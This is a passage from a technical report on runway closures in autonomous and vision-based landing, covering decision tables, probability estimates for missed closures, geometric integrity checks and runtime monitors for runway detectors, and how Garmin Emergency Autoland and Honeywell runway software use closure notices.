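| **Open** | Land, and keep checking both sources | Go around; return only if someone on the ground confirms that the runway is usable | Continue to a fixed decision point, then go around if the image is still unclear |
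| **Closed** | Divert | Divert | Divert |
| **Unknown** | Hold and ask for the runway's status; divert if no answer comes in time | Go around and divert | Divert |

The most tempting mistake is to ignore a closure notice because the runway looks fine. Suppose again that one closure notice in twenty is out of date, and that 20% of closed runways have no mark that the camera can read. The probability that a runway is closed, given a notice and a normal image, is then

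$$\frac{0.95\times 0.2}{0.95\times 0.2 + 0.05\times 1}\approx 0.79.$$

A runway that has been announced as closed but looks open from close range would still be closed about four times in five. From further away, where a cross would not be legible, the image would hardly change the 95% probability of closure based on the notice alone.

When the notices list a runway as open but the camera system detects a cross, false alerts can outnumber correct ones because the notices already cover most closures. If 1% of runways are closed, 1% of closures have no timely notice and 80% of those have readable marks, the system would give a correct warning on eight approaches in 100,000. One false cross in 10,000 approaches would produce more false warnings than that, so the developer should aim for a much lower rate. A go-around is still the right response to an alert, since it takes a few minutes and some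 fuel, while landing among construction equipment can kill people.

The autonomous system's decision point depends on the camera. With the 1,024-pixel example camera, the flat cross becomes legible only about 12 seconds ahead, which leaves little time to confirm it in several images and start climbing. With four times as many pixels across, the aircraft would have about 40 seconds. A developer who wants the camera to be able to stop a landing should therefore choose its resolution by calculating this warning time.

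These rules assume that the aircraft can go elsewhere. If it is short of fuel or its pilot has collapsed, the system should rank the runways within reach instead of excluding some. A runway confirmed as open would come first, then one of unknown status that looks clear. A runway listed as closed would come last, but landing on it may still be better than landing in a field.

### Why two checks are weaker than their product

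Take 10,000 closures. Suppose 1% have no timely notice and 20% have no readable mark. If the two failures are independent, the share of closures that both checks miss is

$$0.01\times 0.20 = 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. But independence is a strong assumption here. The closures most likely to lack a notice are sudden, short ones, and those are also the closures most likely to lack a cross. If every unannounced closure is also unmarked, the joint miss rate is 1%, five times higher, though neither check has become any worse on its own.

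| Closures, out of 10,000 | Failures independent | All unannounced closures unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and readable mark | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Notice only | 1,980 | 1,900 |
| Readable mark only | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, the camera catches nothing that the notices miss. Reality probably lies between the two columns. In general, the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{no notice})\times P(\text{no readable mark}\mid\text{no notice}),$$

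and the second factor is the one that developers will be tempted to replace with the overall figure of 20%.

There are practical reasons to expect this factor to be high. When an aircraft bursts a tyre on landing, the airport's staff tell the controller and drive out to the aircraft before they write a notice, and they may never lay out a cross if they expect to reopen the runway within a quarter of an hour. At a small airport the same person may be responsible for both the notice and the cross, so one absence or misunderstanding can mean that neither is put in place.

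If one runway in a hundred were closed, an aircraft that relied on these two checks alone would be guided to a closed runway about once in 50,000 approaches if the failures were independent, and once in 10,000 if they coincided completely. Those rates are 20 and 100 times the earlier limit for a light aircraft, which is about one in a million.

The calculation also helps in deciding where to spend money. Halving the share of closures without a timely notice halves the joint miss rate in both columns, while improving the camera's recognition of crosses lowers it only in the left-hand column.

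The method suggested earlier looks up old notices and then searches satellite pictures for crosses. It can't measure the second factor, how often unannounced closures have a cross, because it finds only closures that had a notice. For that, a developer would need the airports' own operations logs, to compare the time of each closure with the time its notice appeared. If 1% of closures are unannounced, finding 60 of them means going through logs of about 6,000 closures.

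### Crosses, vehicles and the gap in the notices

A developer can add defences that work even when a closure has not been announced. The most obvious is a network that detects legible closure crosses, but it fails on unmarked closures, and many unannounced closures are probably unmarked.

Obstacle detection fails for different reasons than notices and crosses do, so it is more useful than its modest range suggests. Airports often close a runway suddenly because something is on it, such as a disabled aircraft or a vehicle clearing snow. If an obstacle detector found half of the closures not revealed by either notices or crosses, it would cut the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.5% even in the worst case above. The detector would not help when a runway is closed because of a crack in the pavement or a failed lighting circuit.

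### Checking the runway's shape

The runway's geometry offers another check. Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite receivers use to find faulty signals, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. It uses the fact that four runway corners supply more measurements than the software needs to compute a position:

1. The software fits an aircraft position and attitude to the detected corners, as described earlier.
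2. From that position and attitude, it calculates where the four corners should appear.
3. It measures the gaps between the calculated and the detected corners, called residuals, and divides each by the error that the network expects for that corner.
4. It adds up the squares. If the total is larger than normal errors would plausibly produce, it rejects the image.

The last step relies on the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. Four corners give eight measurements. If the software solves for three position coordinates and three attitude angles, two measurements are left to reveal a conflict. If another sensor supplies the attitude, five are left.

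Valentin and colleagues tested the check on 1,261 validation images from the first LARD dataset. When they simulated a mistake their network sometimes makes, placing the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position, the totals were clearly separated from those of normal images. They also note that the check finds nothing if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, because some wrong position can then fit the corners exactly.

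During works, a large residual shows that the detected corners and the stored coordinates disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The system raises no alarm if the network marks the old threshold and the database still lists it. A fully closed runway produces no alarm either, since its shape has not changed.

The check should work best when the network marks the new layout and the database has the old one. The next table shows estimates of how often it would raise an alarm on a single image, for a runway of 2,400 by 45 m and the 1,024-pixel camera. The calculation assumes errors of one pixel in each corner coordinate and an alarm level exceeded by one in 1,000 normal images.

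| Change not in the database | Distance to the usable threshold | Attitude from another sensor | Attitude from the same corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved 600 m | 2,000 m | About 24% | Under 1% |
| Threshold moved 600 m | 1,000 m | About 74% | About 4% |
| Width cut to 30 m | 1,000 m | About 96% | About 3% |

The right-hand column is low because a small error in pitch can hide most of the conflict. For the moved threshold at 2,000 m, an aircraft position with a pitch error of about half a degree fits the wrong coordinates to within a pixel. A developer using this check for moved thresholds should therefore take attitude from an inertial sensor. Sharper images also help. With four times as many pixels across and the same one-pixel error, the "under 1%" figure rises to about 65%. This is consistent with the clear result Valentin and colleagues obtained with images about 3,000 pixels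 wide.

A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 normal images is too high if a single alarm can end an approach. At about 550 images per approach, 42% of normal approaches would have at least one alarm if the images were independent. The system should require the conflict to persist over many images, because a moved threshold would cause a persistent conflict and a random error usually would not.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* extends the method with a bound on the position error, known as a protection level, that is meant to hold even if the check misses a fault. If the bound exceeds what the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable. With $n$ detected corners and $m$ unknown quantities, the method can monitor at most

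$$n - \frac{m}{2}$$

faulty corners at a time. For four corners and six unknowns the limit is one, but a moved threshold shifts both near corners. If another sensor supplies the attitude, $m$ is 3 and the method can handle two. Otherwise the developer needs more features, such as threshold markings or the angles of the runway's sides.

The protection-level calculation also assumes that corners fail independently and with equal probability. If each corner failed in one image in 1,000, the two near corners would fail together in about one in a million. On a runway with a moved threshold, both near corners are wrong relative to the database in every image. If one landing in 1,000 were on such a runway, the assumption would understate the rate of this fault a thousandfold. The researchers left the measurement of real fault rates to future work, which should count construction as a separate cause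 of faults.

The simulator built by Zhu and colleagues could supply test cases. It provides the coordinates of the runway's corners and of the ends of its side and threshold lines, so a developer can calculate how far a detected line is from its true position. The developer chooses the detector and monitor.

### What three kinds of runtime monitor can catch

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors, which flag output that a system should not trust, into three kinds. They built a simple example of each for runway detection. The last two columns of the table apply their scheme to runway works, which they did not test.

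| Kind of monitor | What they built | Could catch during works | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A rule on the aircraft's position and attitude | Announced closures, if the rule also receives notices | Unannounced closures |
| Unusual input | Limits on the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges | Large changes in appearance, such as glare from work lights | A cross a few pixels wide |
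| Model errors | A comparison of the detector's internal values with those of correct detections | Paint or pavement that confuses the detector | A closed runway that the detector boxes correctly |

The monitor for model errors learns only from detections that the developers counted as correct. If the training data label closed runways as ordinary runways, the monitor learns to accept them. The developers' scoring has the same bias, because rejecting a correctly boxed closed runway would count as a false rejection.

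Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. Without monitors, the detector made at least one error on 20.2% of the images. With all three monitors, undetected errors remained on 10.5% of the images, but the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images when the detector was correct.

The improvement is smaller than the halved error rate suggests, because the monitors together rejected 41% of the images. The detector was wrong on one image in five before monitoring, and still wrong on about 18% of the images the monitors accepted. Rejecting the same number at random would have let errors through on 12% of all images. The monitor for model errors was the most useful, with real errors making up about 38% of its rejections, against 22% for the monitor of operating conditions and 21% for the monitor of unusual inputs. A monitor of operating conditions is not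 mainly meant to find detector errors, so this is not a fair test of its value for closures. The researchers conclude that too many good images are lost for use in safety-critical systems.

In a second experiment with altered images, the researchers added fog of medium strength. The detector was wrong on 26% of the images, but the monitor for unusual inputs rejected 79%, because it reacted to the changed appearance even when the detector could cope with it. New pavement beside a runway might trigger the monitor in the same way and make the system reject runways that are open and correctly marked. Including images of works in the monitor's training data would reduce this problem but make the monitor less sensitive to works.

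They also describe monitors that look for inconsistent output over time, though they did not build one. Such a monitor could detect a threshold estimate that jumps from the old position to the new one late in an approach, provided it reads the network's output before a filter smooths it.

### What systems in service do with closure data

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, is the closest thing to a pilotless landing in ordinary service. It uses satellite positioning and a radio altimeter rather than a learned runway detector, but it too must account for runway closures.

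The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which describes the three aircraft types certified with the system in 2020, warns that the system does not check notices for closed or shortened runways and has no information about people or equipment on them. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), recent versions receive digital NOTAMs and will not select an airport that is "unambiguously NOTAMed as being closed". Older versions might still select an airport with a closed runway. By mid-2024, more than 800 new aircraft had the system, but not all had the newer software.

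The word "unambiguously" implies that the software may still choose an airport whose closure notice it can't interpret with certainty. In the terms of the decision tables above, it would then treat "unknown" much like "open". This is defensible for an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, but it would be a poor rule for routine pilotless flights. The British notice refers to closed airports and doesn't specify how the newer software handles a closed or shortened runway at an airport that is otherwise open.

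Emergency Autoland cannot respond to new information late in the approach. The British authority warns that an aircraft under the system's control will not go around if the runway is blocked. Twin & Turbine (2019) reported that the system can change its choice of runway earlier in the flight, but not once the aircraft reaches the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins. A system with a camera would need to be able to respond after that point, because that is when the camera can provide most of its additional information.

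The system partly makes up for this by broadcasting its intended runway and the time to landing. As it nears the airport, it repeats the message every 90 seconds on the local frequency, which gives staff a chance to move vehicles off the runway. It also tends to choose airports with air traffic services. Controllers can clear the runway, but they cannot send the aircraft to another one because it does not follow their instructions. A routine pilotless system could make the same broadcast and also accept replies.

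Marketing material is less precise. Garmin lists runway length, distance, fuel range and "other factors" as criteria for choosing an airport. Cirrus' page *Vision Jet*, about a jet that has the system, mentions real-time data on "runway availability", which could mean closures or only whether a suitable runway is within reach. An assessor should ask for an exact list of the notice types that each software version decodes.

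Garmin has gone further in its planning software. In November 2025, iPad Pilot News' *Garmin Pilot adds graphical NOTAMs to SmartCharts* (2025) described an update to the company's tablet app that draws closures on airport diagrams. African Pilot's *garmin smartcharts adds graphical notams overlay to alert pilots to surface closures* reports that closed runways appear in red with a yellow X at each end. Runways with conditional closures appear in yellow, and the pilot has to read the notice to learn the conditions. Yellow is therefore the app's version of the "unknown" state, and the app depends on a person to resolve it.

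Products that warn crews about the wrong runway mostly rely on stored data. Honeywell Aerospace reports that its SmartRunway and SmartLanding software is on about 5,000 commercial aircraft, around a fifth of the world's fleet. According to Honeywell's *six facts about our smart runway safety solutions*, the software compares the aircraft's position with a runway database. If these are its only inputs, it can identify which runway an aircraft is on, or that it is on a taxiway, but it would treat a closed runway like an open one.

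Southwest Airlines has been fitting this runway safety software to its whole Boeing 737 fleet. Ewing, in *Southwest Outfits Fleet With Runway Safety System to Assist Pilots*, links the decision to several incidents, including one in which a crew took off from a closed runway at Portland, Maine, and another in which a crew nearly took off from a taxiway at Orlando. The software should help in cases like Orlando. It would probably not have raised an alert at Portland unless it had also received closure notices, because the crew was on a real runway whose position and length matched the database.
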